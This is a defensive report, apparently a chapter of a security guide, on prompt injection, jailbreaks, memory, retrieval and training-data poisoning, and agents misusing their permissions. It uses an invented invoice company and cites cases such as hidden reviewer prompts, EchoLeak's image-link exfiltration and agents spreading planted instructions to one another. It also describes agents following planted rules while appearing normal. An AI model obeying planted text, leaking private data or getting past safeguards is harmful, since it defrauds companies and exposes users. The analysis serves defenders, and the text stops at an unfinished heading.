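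Conference organisers have produced stronger evidence that hidden text affects real reviews by using the method themselves. For the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a team led by Nihar Shah put hidden prompts into every submitted paper. Shah told The Transmitter that these identified hundreds of referees who were using AI when they weren't supposed to (*Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*). *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The papers were linked to 398 "reciprocal" reviewers, researchers who review other papers while their own are under consideration.

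These reviewers were experts who had submitted the reviews under their own names, yet many of them evidently didn't notice what the hidden text had added. The organisers wanted to reveal AI use, so the case doesn't measure how far an attacker could move a score. It also doesn't show how many reviewers used AI without being caught. It does show that banning AI use doesn't remove the risk. The same is true for a company whose clerks paste invoices into an unapproved chatbot.

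By November 2026, hidden instructions had reached published papers. Taylor & Francis investigated an article in a biomechanics journal and retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) describes a separate case, which Nick Brown of Linnaeus University found by searching a preprint's text. The instruction was inside a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The journal version doesn't contain it, which is consistent with authors removing such instructions before publication.

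Litigants have also tried prompt injection. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a US plaintiff who hid instructions in white three-point text, asking any AI that processed the filing to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically. Nothing in the account suggests that the text influenced a ruling.

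There is less evidence on CV screening. Lin writes that job applicants have hidden text in their résumés, while The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* describes the trick as working "at least in theory". Both can be right, because applicants who try it seldom learn whether it helped. Most public cases in all these fields involve people who got caught, so it is hard to estimate from them how often the trick succeeds.

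### Which safeguards text can override

A safeguard is a rule or mechanism meant to stop the system from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. Whether planted text can bypass a safeguard depends largely on where the safeguard is.

The operator can write a rule in the prompt, as the invented company does with its requirement to check any change of bank details. Such a rule is easy to add and edit, but the model processes it in the same sequence of tokens as the invoice. An attacker can use planted text to contradict the rule, claim an exception to it or claim that someone has already done the check. The model's training makes it likely to follow the operator's rule anyway, but doesn't guarantee it.

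Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This behavior is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, which an invoice cannot change. But the model's answer also depends on its input, so the right input can still produce an answer that the training was meant to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons. Developers train a model both to refuse harmful requests and to follow instructions, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of training, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

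Developers mostly train models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. Changing a supplier's account number is ordinary office work, so the invoice assistant might do it even if its model never failed to refuse a harmful request.

A check in ordinary code outside the model is the hardest safeguard for text to override. If the payment software rejects any new account number that a second person hasn't approved, a convincing invoice makes no difference, because the code doesn't interpret the invoice's wording. David C recommends concentrating on safeguards of this kind, which behave the same way every time.

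A check in code can fail if the information it uses is false. Suppose the software releases a new account number once a field called "check completed" contains "yes". If the assistant can fill in that field, planted text can get it to do so, and the code, working as designed, will then approve the change. The company has to let only the staff who phone suppliers fill in the field. Code also needs a rule with exact conditions, so it can compare two totals but can't decide whether a summary of a contract is fair.

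Many products sold as external safeguards are language models that scan the input or output for problems. They fall somewhere between a learned refusal and a check in code, because planted text can't rewrite them but they still have to interpret it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that these filters may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. How often they catch an injection depends heavily on how the tester attacks them.

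### Where injection and jailbreaking overlap

Jailbreaking mostly attacks a model's learned refusals, while injection mostly attacks the operator's or user's instructions, so asking which safeguard failed is a quick way to sort incidents. Some incidents involve both. If a web page led an assistant to write abusive messages that its training would normally prevent, the page would have injected an instruction and jailbroken the model. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct attack by the system's user, but also list jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, because a third party can plant the same kind of text in a document.

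*AI Insights* (2026), a set of guidance notes from the UK government, describes jailbreaking as an attempt to reach the model's internal workings, and injection as manipulation of its output. The description of jailbreaking is misleading because most jailbreaks use only text and don't access the model's internals. A risk manager who relied on it might wrongly conclude that text in a supplier's invoice can't jailbreak a model.

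### How well learned refusals hold

Most published tests of safeguards measure jailbreaks. They show how well a safeguard can resist adversarial text when its developer has spent heavily on it, but they don't measure how likely the assistant is to follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models by posing as an attacker. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the effort required had risen sharply. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours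 of expert labour may be a less reliable barrier than they seemed.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated how much money an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

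| Model (July 2026) | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every domain tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

AISI broke every system it tested, while FAR.AI failed to break two models. These results are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI combined known techniques automatically, held some attacks back and assumed an attacker who makes little effort, whereas AISI's experts were willing to invent new techniques. FAR.AI warns that its result does not show that the models are safe, and it found that expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

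For someone choosing a model, the most useful finding may be that general ability had little to do with resistance to attacks. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance and found an $R^2$ of 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. That effort is also uneven within a single model, and safeguards against biological misuse are much stronger than those for most other categories. A strong result on biology is therefore little reason to expect similar resistance when the model handles supplier records.

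*AI Insights* adds that safeguards and tests rarely transfer fully from one version of a model to the next. The company should therefore also review its register entry whenever the vendor changes the model.

### What an auditor would find at the invented company

Three months before an audit, an AI assistant compares a supplier's £2,400 invoice with the original order for £2,000. Text planted in the invoice causes the assistant to report that the two match, and the clerk approves the payment. In the same month, text planted in a different invoice causes the assistant to process a change of bank details without asking for the required check.

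| Record | After the false summary | After the skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | An accurate entry for £2,400, with the clerk's approval | Accurate entries for payments to the account on file |
| Purchase order | A total of £2,000, which contradicts the summary | Nothing unusual |
| Invoice file as received | Text addressed to the assistant, perhaps invisible on the page | The same |
| Stored input and output | The planted text, followed by the claim of a match | The operator's rule and the planted text together, with no request for a check |
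| Log of calls to suppliers | Nothing relevant | No call about the new account |

The assistant can't write to the purchase order or the call log, so those records would reveal that something went wrong. An investigator would need the invoice file and the stored input to find out why.

Many companies would no longer have those two records. Some systems keep a scanned image of each invoice and discard the original file, along with any text that didn't show on the page. Others record what the assistant did but not what it read. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Such a log would contain every supplier's prices, so the company would have to restrict who can read it.

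Finding planted text doesn't prove that it caused the false summary, since the assistant might have misread the total anyway. The auditor can test this by running the stored input again many times, with and without the suspicious passage, and comparing how often the assistant wrongly reports a match:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

If the model reports a match in 18 of 20 runs with the passage and in 1 of 20 without it, then $\Delta$ is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the passage almost certainly caused the result. A value near zero would suggest an ordinary error. The test needs the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn by then.

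Without the stored input, the auditor has only an invoice that doesn't match its order and a clerk's name on the approval, and would naturally conclude that the clerk was careless.

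## Poisoned documents, memories and training data

A false summary damages one decision, but planted text that gets into stored data can keep doing damage long after the company has dealt with the invoice. Security researchers call this kind of corruption "poisoning."

Bad text can remain in a retrieval store, the assistant's saved memory, the business records the assistant edits, or the data developers use to train a model. The table lists memory and records separately because they need different repairs.

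| Place | Who can write to it | When the model reads it back | How long the effect lasts | What repair requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Anyone whose documents the company files or collects | When a question resembles the document | Until someone removes the document | Deleting every copy and checking the answers that relied on it |
| Saved memory | The assistant, sometimes at the prompting of outside text | In every session, or when the assistant searches its memory | Until someone deletes the entry, though newer entries may crowd it out | Deleting the entry and any later ones that grew out of it |
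| Business records | Staff and the assistant, through their usual tools | When a task needs the record; payment software reads it too | Until someone corrects it | Restoring the right value and tracing every transaction that used the wrong one |
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects, or who supplies examples | Never as text, because training has already changed the model's parameters | Until further training weakens it or a new model replaces the old one | Retraining from a point before the bad data |

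### Where injection ends and poisoning begins

Prompt injection can leave stored data untouched, for example when it only causes the assistant to write a false summary. Poisoning can work without any instruction. For example, a supplier might send a letter claiming that its contract allows a 10% price rise every year, and someone might file it in the retrieval store. When a clerk asks about the price months later, the assistant could quote the letter.

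Prompt injection and data poisoning overlap when an injected instruction makes the assistant change stored data, as when an invoice leads it to replace a bank account number. They also overlap when a stored document carries an instruction. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "direct" and "indirect" to describe how an attack arrives, and "memory poisoning" to name what it damages. A register entry can therefore record both.

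The distinction matters most when a company buys detection software, because a false fact contains no instruction for the software to find. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested four injection detectors on texts meant to plant entries in an agent's memory. The best detector caught 84% of the texts that contained commands or suspicious repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work.

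### Retrieval stores

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues worked out that a planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

In one experiment, researchers chose a set of questions, picked a false answer to each, and added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones. Although the simulated attacker couldn't read the store or query the model, the system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions.

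The model reads only what the search returns, so it hardly matters that five texts in 2.7 million is about one in 540,000. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the method works only if the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the retrieved documents. If the invoice assistant retrieves five documents about a price and three are false, the thousands of correct files elsewhere in the store don't affect the answer.

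The 97% figure is now mostly of historical interest because Zou and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. Attack methods have also improved, and some later ones need only one planted text per question.

Researchers responded with filters that screen each retrieved document before the model sees it, and many reported near-perfect detection. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that these scores depend heavily on how the testers made the poisoned texts. Of 21 published evaluations, at least eight used texts with a telltale feature that an attacker could leave out, and five more used texts that stood out by length or repetition. Kumar and Sahaym removed the feature from Zou and colleagues' texts and tested them on a rebuilt version of one published filter. The search still returned 93% of the texts, but the share that the filter missed rose from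 19% to 76%.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations also gave no false-positive rate (the share of clean documents that the filter blocks) for the setting in use. A detection rate means little without that number, because a filter that blocked every supplier's letter would catch every poisoned one.

Kumar and Sahaym don't offer a better filter, and an attacker who knew how theirs worked got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it. The invented company may do better by controlling what enters the store. If it keeps signed contracts and suppliers' letters in separate collections, and has the assistant answer questions about agreed prices only from the contracts, the false letter has no effect on the answer.

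### Saved memory and business records

Many assistants keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or lessons from past tasks. Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which an agent writes these notes. It may obey an explicit command to remember something, follow a standing rule to save whatever seems useful, condense a long conversation when its context fills up, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires an instruction in the text, so an agent can save a line from an invoice to memory just because it seems useful.

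Companies have already tried to exploit this for marketing. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) reports 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses, found over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic. The companies put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, to get the reader's assistant to treat them as trusted sources from then on. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time, so the number of memories that changed is unknown.

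An assistant's exposure to memory poisoning depends a lot on its design. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model in both. The planted content reached OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and Hermes's 67% of the time. Once there, it influenced a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. The success rate across both steps, averaged over attack types, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes is more convenient but easier to poison because it saves information more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

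Xie and colleagues split the process into three steps after the text arrives. If $W$ is the share of attempts that produce a write, $I$ the share of those writes that a later session reads, and $A$ the share of those readings that change what the agent does, then the overall success rate is

$$E = W \times I \times A$$

The 486 test cases covered shopping, travel and finance, and $E$ averaged 41.9% across five models. Models with similar totals can have different weaknesses. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 made the write only 37% of the time but almost always acted on it later, for a total of 35%. Llama-3.1-8B made the write 96% of the time but acted on only 40% of what it read back, for a total of 28%. A company using GLM-5.1 would gain most from blocking writes. Llama's weak point was the write, but its later behaviour already gave some protection. The agent received the hostile text as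 a request in these tests, which probably makes a write more likely than if the text were buried in an invoice.

False facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. To change which hotel an agent chooses, a stored note has to overcome the agent's own criteria, but the agent usually has no competing information about a stored fact such as a bank account number.

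Poisoned memories tend to lose influence over time, but not in every memory system. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with each of five memory systems by planting text in one tool result, then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. The text influenced at least one later task in 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Tuning the text to the system raised the range to 30–71%. The effect weakened over dozens of sessions in four of the systems but held steady in the fifth, Letta, which keeps some of its memory permanently in the agent's context.

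Yang and colleagues also filled the memories with about 48 benign conversations before planting the tuned text. The poison then affected roughly 5% of later tasks or fewer in every system, and none in Letta. This is encouraging for assistants with a long history, but 45% of runs in Memora still contained at least one affected task, and a single affected task is enough to misdirect a payment.

Poison can also spread, because an agent that acts on a false entry may save a note about what it did, and that note then supports the original entry. With the untuned text, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these later notes. Deleting only the original entry could therefore leave the false information in place.

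The closest published parallel to the invoice case is in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). An agent reads a note saying that future expense summaries should name a different company as the payee. The researchers remove the note and start a new session, in which a user asks for a routine summary. The summary is complete and tidy but names the attacker's payee. The researchers ran 192 indirect cases of this general kind three times on four combinations of agent and model. The agent followed the planted rule in 59% to 76% of the episodes where it had kept the rule in memory. In 56% it followed the rule, finished the user's task and behaved normally throughout, so a supervisor watching for odd behaviour would have seen none.

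Those percentages leave out every episode in which the agent didn't keep the rule. The agent was also asked to adopt a workflow convention, which made it more likely to keep the rule. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens after a bad write than of how often bad writes occur.

Once written, a false account number in a supplier record is more likely to have an effect than a false memory. Payment software looks up the number for every payment and uses it without checking it, so $I$ and $A$ are both close to 1. Filters on the model's input can't help once the false number is in the file, because the payment software doesn't use the model. The company can reduce the risk only by lowering $W$, the chance that the false number gets into the file.

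### Training data

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish text there to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The planted text changes the model's parameters during training and needn't appear in any later input, so this attack isn't prompt injection.

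In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough even for the largest models, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

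A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one, such as approving a particular supplier's invoices, may need more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made the model switch languages became weaker as training continued on clean text.

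Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker has to influence the training process. This is compatible with the low document count, since an attacker who needs few documents may still struggle to get them into the training set. The real cases they list all involved systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot within a day of its 2016 release after users taught it bad behaviour, and attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter.

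The invented company would recreate that condition if it fine-tuned its assistant every month on the invoices it had just processed. A false match approved by a clerk would become an example of a correct one, and an injection that passed the checks would become training data. Legitimate invoices might not dilute the bad ones. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

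Repair is also hardest here, because nobody can simply delete a document's influence from a trained model. Vassilev and colleagues describe two kinds of "unlearning", which developers study mainly for privacy requests. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. Approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters to reduce the unwanted influence, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore keep the version from before each round and a list of the examples it used. A company that only rents a model can do little except test new versions and be ready to switch.

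### Controls on what gets stored

Most of these controls are familiar from ordinary record-keeping, but they need some adjustment when a language model does the writing.

**Provenance** comes first because the other controls depend on it. Each stored entry should include its source document, the sender, the program that wrote it and the time. In *Guarding AI memory*, Microsoft (2026) recommends establishing both the source and the user's intent before an assistant saves anything. Ordinary software should attach the source, because the model can't identify it reliably and planted text could include a false origin. Summarizing a conversation is particularly risky because the summary can merge a supplier's claim with the clerk's own words.

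**Approval before writes** holds a change until a person approves it or it passes a fixed rule. For a change to a supplier's bank account, the approver should see the old number, the new number and the document that prompted the change before phoning the supplier. The company couldn't do this for every memory entry, so it should reserve approval for fields that affect payments. Automatic checks can cover some of the rest. Microsoft 365 Copilot strips suspected injections before saving and compares every explicit memory write with what the user wanted. A buyer should ask how well such a product covers writes that nobody explicitly requested.

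*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that checks made when an entry is written to memory are much less effective when the attack is more complicated than a single bad entry. Some entries look harmless alone and mislead only in combination, and others have no effect until a certain context arises. Microsoft accordingly treats reading from memory as a separate risk decision, with a fresh check for relevance, age and tampering.

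**Quarantine** stops the assistant from using new entries from outsiders until someone has checked them. This also delays honest entries, such as a supplier's real change of address. Dash and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the system ranks entries from untrusted sources lower when it searches.

**Versioning and rollback** keep the old value when a new one replaces it, so staff can undo a change. Restoring a whole store to last month's copy is quick, but it discards every legitimate edit made since. With provenance, the company can reverse only the changes that came from a particular document. Microsoft also recommends letting users review and delete what an assistant has saved. This works well for preferences but would work less well for account numbers, since few clerks would recognise a false one.

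### One false account number

On 4 March the invoice assistant opens an invoice containing planted text and replaces a supplier's bank account number. The supplier keeps sending genuine invoices, ten a month at £30,000 each. On 6 May the supplier phones to ask about two months of missing money, and the company finds that it has sent 20 payments, worth £600,000, to a stranger's account.

The team's work then goes roughly as follows:

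1. It contacts the bank, blocks further payments to the account, and removes the assistant's permission to edit supplier records.
2. It reads the version history, which shows when the number changed and which invoice the assistant was processing.
3. It searches all payments for the false account number instead of the supplier's name. This turns up three more payments, worth £12,000, to a subsidiary whose record the assistant had changed to match.
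4. It looks for everything else the assistant wrote because of that invoice, and finds a saved note that the supplier changed banks in March.
5. It confirms the correct number by phone and restores that field in both records, leaving the other suppliers' honest changes alone.
6. It deletes the note, takes the invoice out of the retrieval store and keeps a copy as evidence.
7. It corrects the accounts, which show £612,000 of bills as paid although the company probably still owes the money.

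If the team had corrected the records and missed the note, the assistant might have detected the mismatch when the next invoice arrived and put the false number back. If the company had kept no version history, the search by account number would still have found the payments, but nothing would have connected them to the invoice or the note. If the company had required a phone call before the new number took effect, the fraud would probably have ended on 4 March at no cost.

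Every backup of the supplier file from 4 March to 6 May also contains the false number. If a server fails in June and someone restores an April backup, the company will start paying the stranger again unless the team has kept a list of corrections to reapply.

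## Unauthorised extraction and misuse of the system's permissions

The stranger who collected £612,000 had no account or password for the invented company's systems. They sent an invoice, and the assistant carried out the remaining steps with its own access. An attacker could use the same method to make the assistant disclose private data or take other actions.

### How planted text borrows authority

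The attack needs nobody at the company to do anything unusual:

1. The attacker sends a document, which anyone can do because the company wants to receive invoices.
2. The model reads the document and generates a tool call, such as a request to replace a supplier's account number.
3. Ordinary software passes the request on with the assistant's credentials attached.
4. The supplier file checks whether those credentials permit the change. They do, so the new number goes in.

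The check in the last step has three inputs:

$$\text{allowed}(\text{account}, \text{action}, \text{record})$$

The tool has no input for who wanted the action, so it gives the same answer for a real change of bank and a fraudulent one. This is David C's confused deputy problem from the tool's side.

An attacker's access depends on the permissions of the account the agent uses. Some agents use the account of the person they are working for. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this arrangement in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An outsider can't query Copilot but can email an employee, and Copilot can read every message and file that the employee can open.

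Other agents use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool that is supposed to read the current user's documents but connects through an account that can open everyone's. If the invented company set up its assistant that way, an injection in the most junior clerk's session could reach the finance director's files.

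### The three conditions for extraction

An attacker who wants data has to get it out as well as find it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together allow this:

- **Untrusted input:** the agent reads text that an attacker could have written.
- **Private data:** the agent can reach information that the attacker wants and doesn't have.
- **A route outward:** the agent can cause data to go somewhere the attacker can see it.

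Removing any one of these prevents extraction. If the agent reads only text that trusted staff wrote, an outsider cannot give it instructions. An agent without access to private data may obey the attacker but has nothing to reveal. If the agent has no way to send data out, it might copy an entire price list into its context, but the list would stay there.

Checking for these three conditions is more useful than asking whether an agent is "secure", because someone can do it by reading a list of tools. The result also doesn't depend on how clever the planted text is. But the person checking has to look at the tools together. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. A mail reader, a file search and a web browser might each pass a security review alone,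 but meet all three conditions when connected to the same agent. GitHub's official connector met all three by itself, because it could read public problem reports, open private code and publish proposed changes.

The conditions can be met at different times. If an agent reads a stranger's document on Monday and saves an instruction from it to memory, the agent may still act on that instruction on Thursday, in a session where it opens only internal files. The check should therefore cover every session that shares a memory.

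Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of extraction between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. This was sensible because the route was the one condition they could remove without making the product useless. However, many of the repaired products could still follow planted text, so a new feature that sends data out could make extraction possible again.

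### Routes outward

A company that searches for routes by asking "can it send email?" will miss most of them. They fall into four classes.

| Route | How the data leaves | Does an employee have to act? | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The agent includes it in an email, chat or form | Only if the agent drafts and a person sends | Remove sending, or fix the recipients and wording |
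| Web requests | The request carries it to an outside server | No | Block network access, or allow only listed addresses |
| Links and images in output | The address of the link or image contains it | For a link, yes; for an image that loads automatically, no | Display answers as plain text |
| Shared records | The agent writes it where an outsider can read it | No | Keep the agent from writing to anything outsiders can see |

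Links and images are easy to overlook because the agent seems only to be answering a question. The software that displays the answer makes the request, so a log of the agent's tool calls may contain nothing suspicious.

Lists of approved addresses can also fail, because a large cloud provider's domain may host thousands of services. If one of those services fetches pages on request, a system allowed to reach the domain can reach the rest of the internet through it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 list recommends sandboxing, here meaning restrictions on the network resources and internal services that a model can reach. These restrictions can close routes that nobody has thought to list.

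Shared records may be the hardest to control, because writing in them is often the agent's job. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that held one person's private information while dealing with someone who wanted it. The agents' defence was an elaborate set of written rules about identity and consent, which the model itself had to apply. The agents leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items under the attacks the defence was designed for, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new attacks, including one that presented the request as joint work on a shared document.

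None of the three used prompt injection. The other party asked for things in a way that the model didn't recognise as a request for private information. So even a perfect defence against injection would leave some extraction possible, while closing the route by which data leaves would help against both injection and requests like these. When Shim and colleagues added a check outside the model to every attempt to write or share, leakage through the shared-document attack fell from 52.2% to 0.5%.

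### Connected data, system prompts and training data

News reports use "data leak" for three quite different losses, and only one of them depends on what the agent has permission to open.

**Connected data** is the data the agent can reach through its tools and retrieval store, such as supplier prices, emails and contracts. It is usually the most valuable data, it changes daily, and the company can remove the agent's access to it by changing permissions. The three conditions describe this case.

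**The system prompt** is already in the model's input, so no tool call is needed to fetch it. In direct injection, the attacker also reads the answer, so the answer itself can deliver the prompt to them. The damage depends on what the operator put there. Someone who extracts the invoice assistant's matching rules learns how large a discrepancy it will accept, which is useful to a dishonest supplier. Leaking a password would be far worse. OWASP listed system prompt leakage separately from sensitive information disclosure in 2025, and its 2026 list keeps a similar distinction under the name "hidden context exposure". It is safest to assume that a determined user can read the prompt, so the operator should keep secrets out of it.

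**Memorised training data** is text that a model can reproduce because its parameters retain traces of it from training. Permission settings in the company's own software don't affect this. If the company rents a general model and never trains it on supplier files, the model can't reproduce them this way. If the company fine-tunes the model on those files, an answer about one supplier could reveal another's prices, even with every tool switched off.

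### Actions that change something

Misuse requires fewer conditions than extraction. A planted instruction to delete every draft payment needs only untrusted input and a tool that can delete them, not access to private data or a way to send data out. A company could therefore pass Willison's test and still be exposed to large losses.

Payments are the obvious target. An ordinary office agent's payment tool may be limited to preparing drafts, but agents that shop or trade for their users can often make payments themselves.

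Deletion matters mostly where there is no recent copy. It also damages availability, which a register entry under data integrity can easily leave out.

Code execution is more open-ended, because a program can do anything its account allows. Coding agents routinely run commands, so an injected request to run one looks ordinary. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (July 2026) described a demonstration against Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. A code repository that looked clean could expose the developer to a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of the machine, and could put stored credentials at risk.

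When an agent publishes software, a prompt injection can harm everyone who installs that software. The loss depends on how many people trust the publisher, and may have little to do with the size of the company attacked.

Planted text can also make an agent pass on the instruction itself. Researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, showed that such text can spread between agents through persistent prompt files, which hold standing instructions that an agent rereads in later work. According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), a one-paragraph warning cut the spread to near zero. The warning is easy to add and worth including, but it is also text in the model's input, so an attacker who wrote with it in mind might do better. The equivalent danger for the invoice assistant is that it passes the instruction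 on in a reply that a supplier's own AI system reads.

### What sets the size of the loss

An injection's success depends on the model and the planted text, but the damage it does depends mostly on the company's earlier choices. OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes.

Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the task doesn't require. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might pick a ready-made tool that can also edit and delete them. Excessive permissions mean that the account behind the tool has more access than the task requires, as when an agent that only looks things up uses a database login that can also update records. Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take a high-impact action without anyone else confirming it.

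Removing a function from a tool can leave the underlying permission in place. If the company takes the "edit" button out of a tool but doesn't change the login the tool uses, a second tool with the same login can still edit.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email using a tool that can also send messages. A hostile email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP lists three remedies: a tool that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must review and send every message. Any of them could have prevented the loss, but the third is less dependable because it relies on the user reading each draft before sending it.

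Autonomy also raised the severity of a flaw that involved no planted text. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found a way for any browser extension to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The other extension forged a click, and Claude's extension did not check whether the click was real. Manifold rated the flaw high by default, but critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode.

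A company can put a rough ceiling on its own exposure. If $v$ is the largest payment the agent can make alone, $r$ the number it can make in an hour, and $t$ the hours before someone notices, the most it can lose is

$$L_{\max} = v \times r \times t$$

Suppose the invented company began letting its assistant release payments of up to £25,000 without a clerk. Ten thousand invoices a month is about 60 per working hour. If the treasurer checked the account every four hours, the maximum loss between checks would be £25,000 × 60 × 4, or £6 million.

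OWASP suggests rate limits to reduce such damage. A general limit wouldn't help much here, because the assistant has to make 60 legitimate payments an hour. A limit on payments to account numbers the company has never paid before would be much better. If the company allowed three of those a day, thieves could take at most £75,000 a day through new accounts, and few real suppliers would notice any delay.

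Better models reduce how often attacks succeed. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against prompt injection one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. If that held for the company's own invoices, there would be far fewer incidents, but $L_{\max}$ would still be £6 million. Reducing the agent's scope also limits the damage from the model's own errors, which OWASP counts among the triggers of excessive agency.

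### EchoLeak: a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. One email from outside an organisation could lead Copilot to put internal data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would then load the image automatically, sending the data out in the request.

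The attack met all three of Willison's conditions. The email was the untrusted input, the employee's files and messages were the private data, and the image was the route for sending data out. Microsoft checked the input with a classifier for injected text. It restricted the output with a filter that removed outside links from answers and a list of approved addresses for images. The researchers got past all three controls. The answer also did not mention the email, so an employee who saw something odd would probably have taken it for a broken image.

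People call the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click a link. The victim still had to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email, but that is a weak barrier in an office where people ask for summaries of their inbox every morning.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, so no harm has been confirmed. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" is accurate only for the product, because the attacker was a research team. "First" is also doubtful, because Willison lists similar demonstrations going back to 2023.

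According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly also added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. These options remove the untrusted input rather than the extraction route. However, Copilot may then ignore an outside email that the employee wanted it to consider.

### Cline: a real attack on a software supply chain

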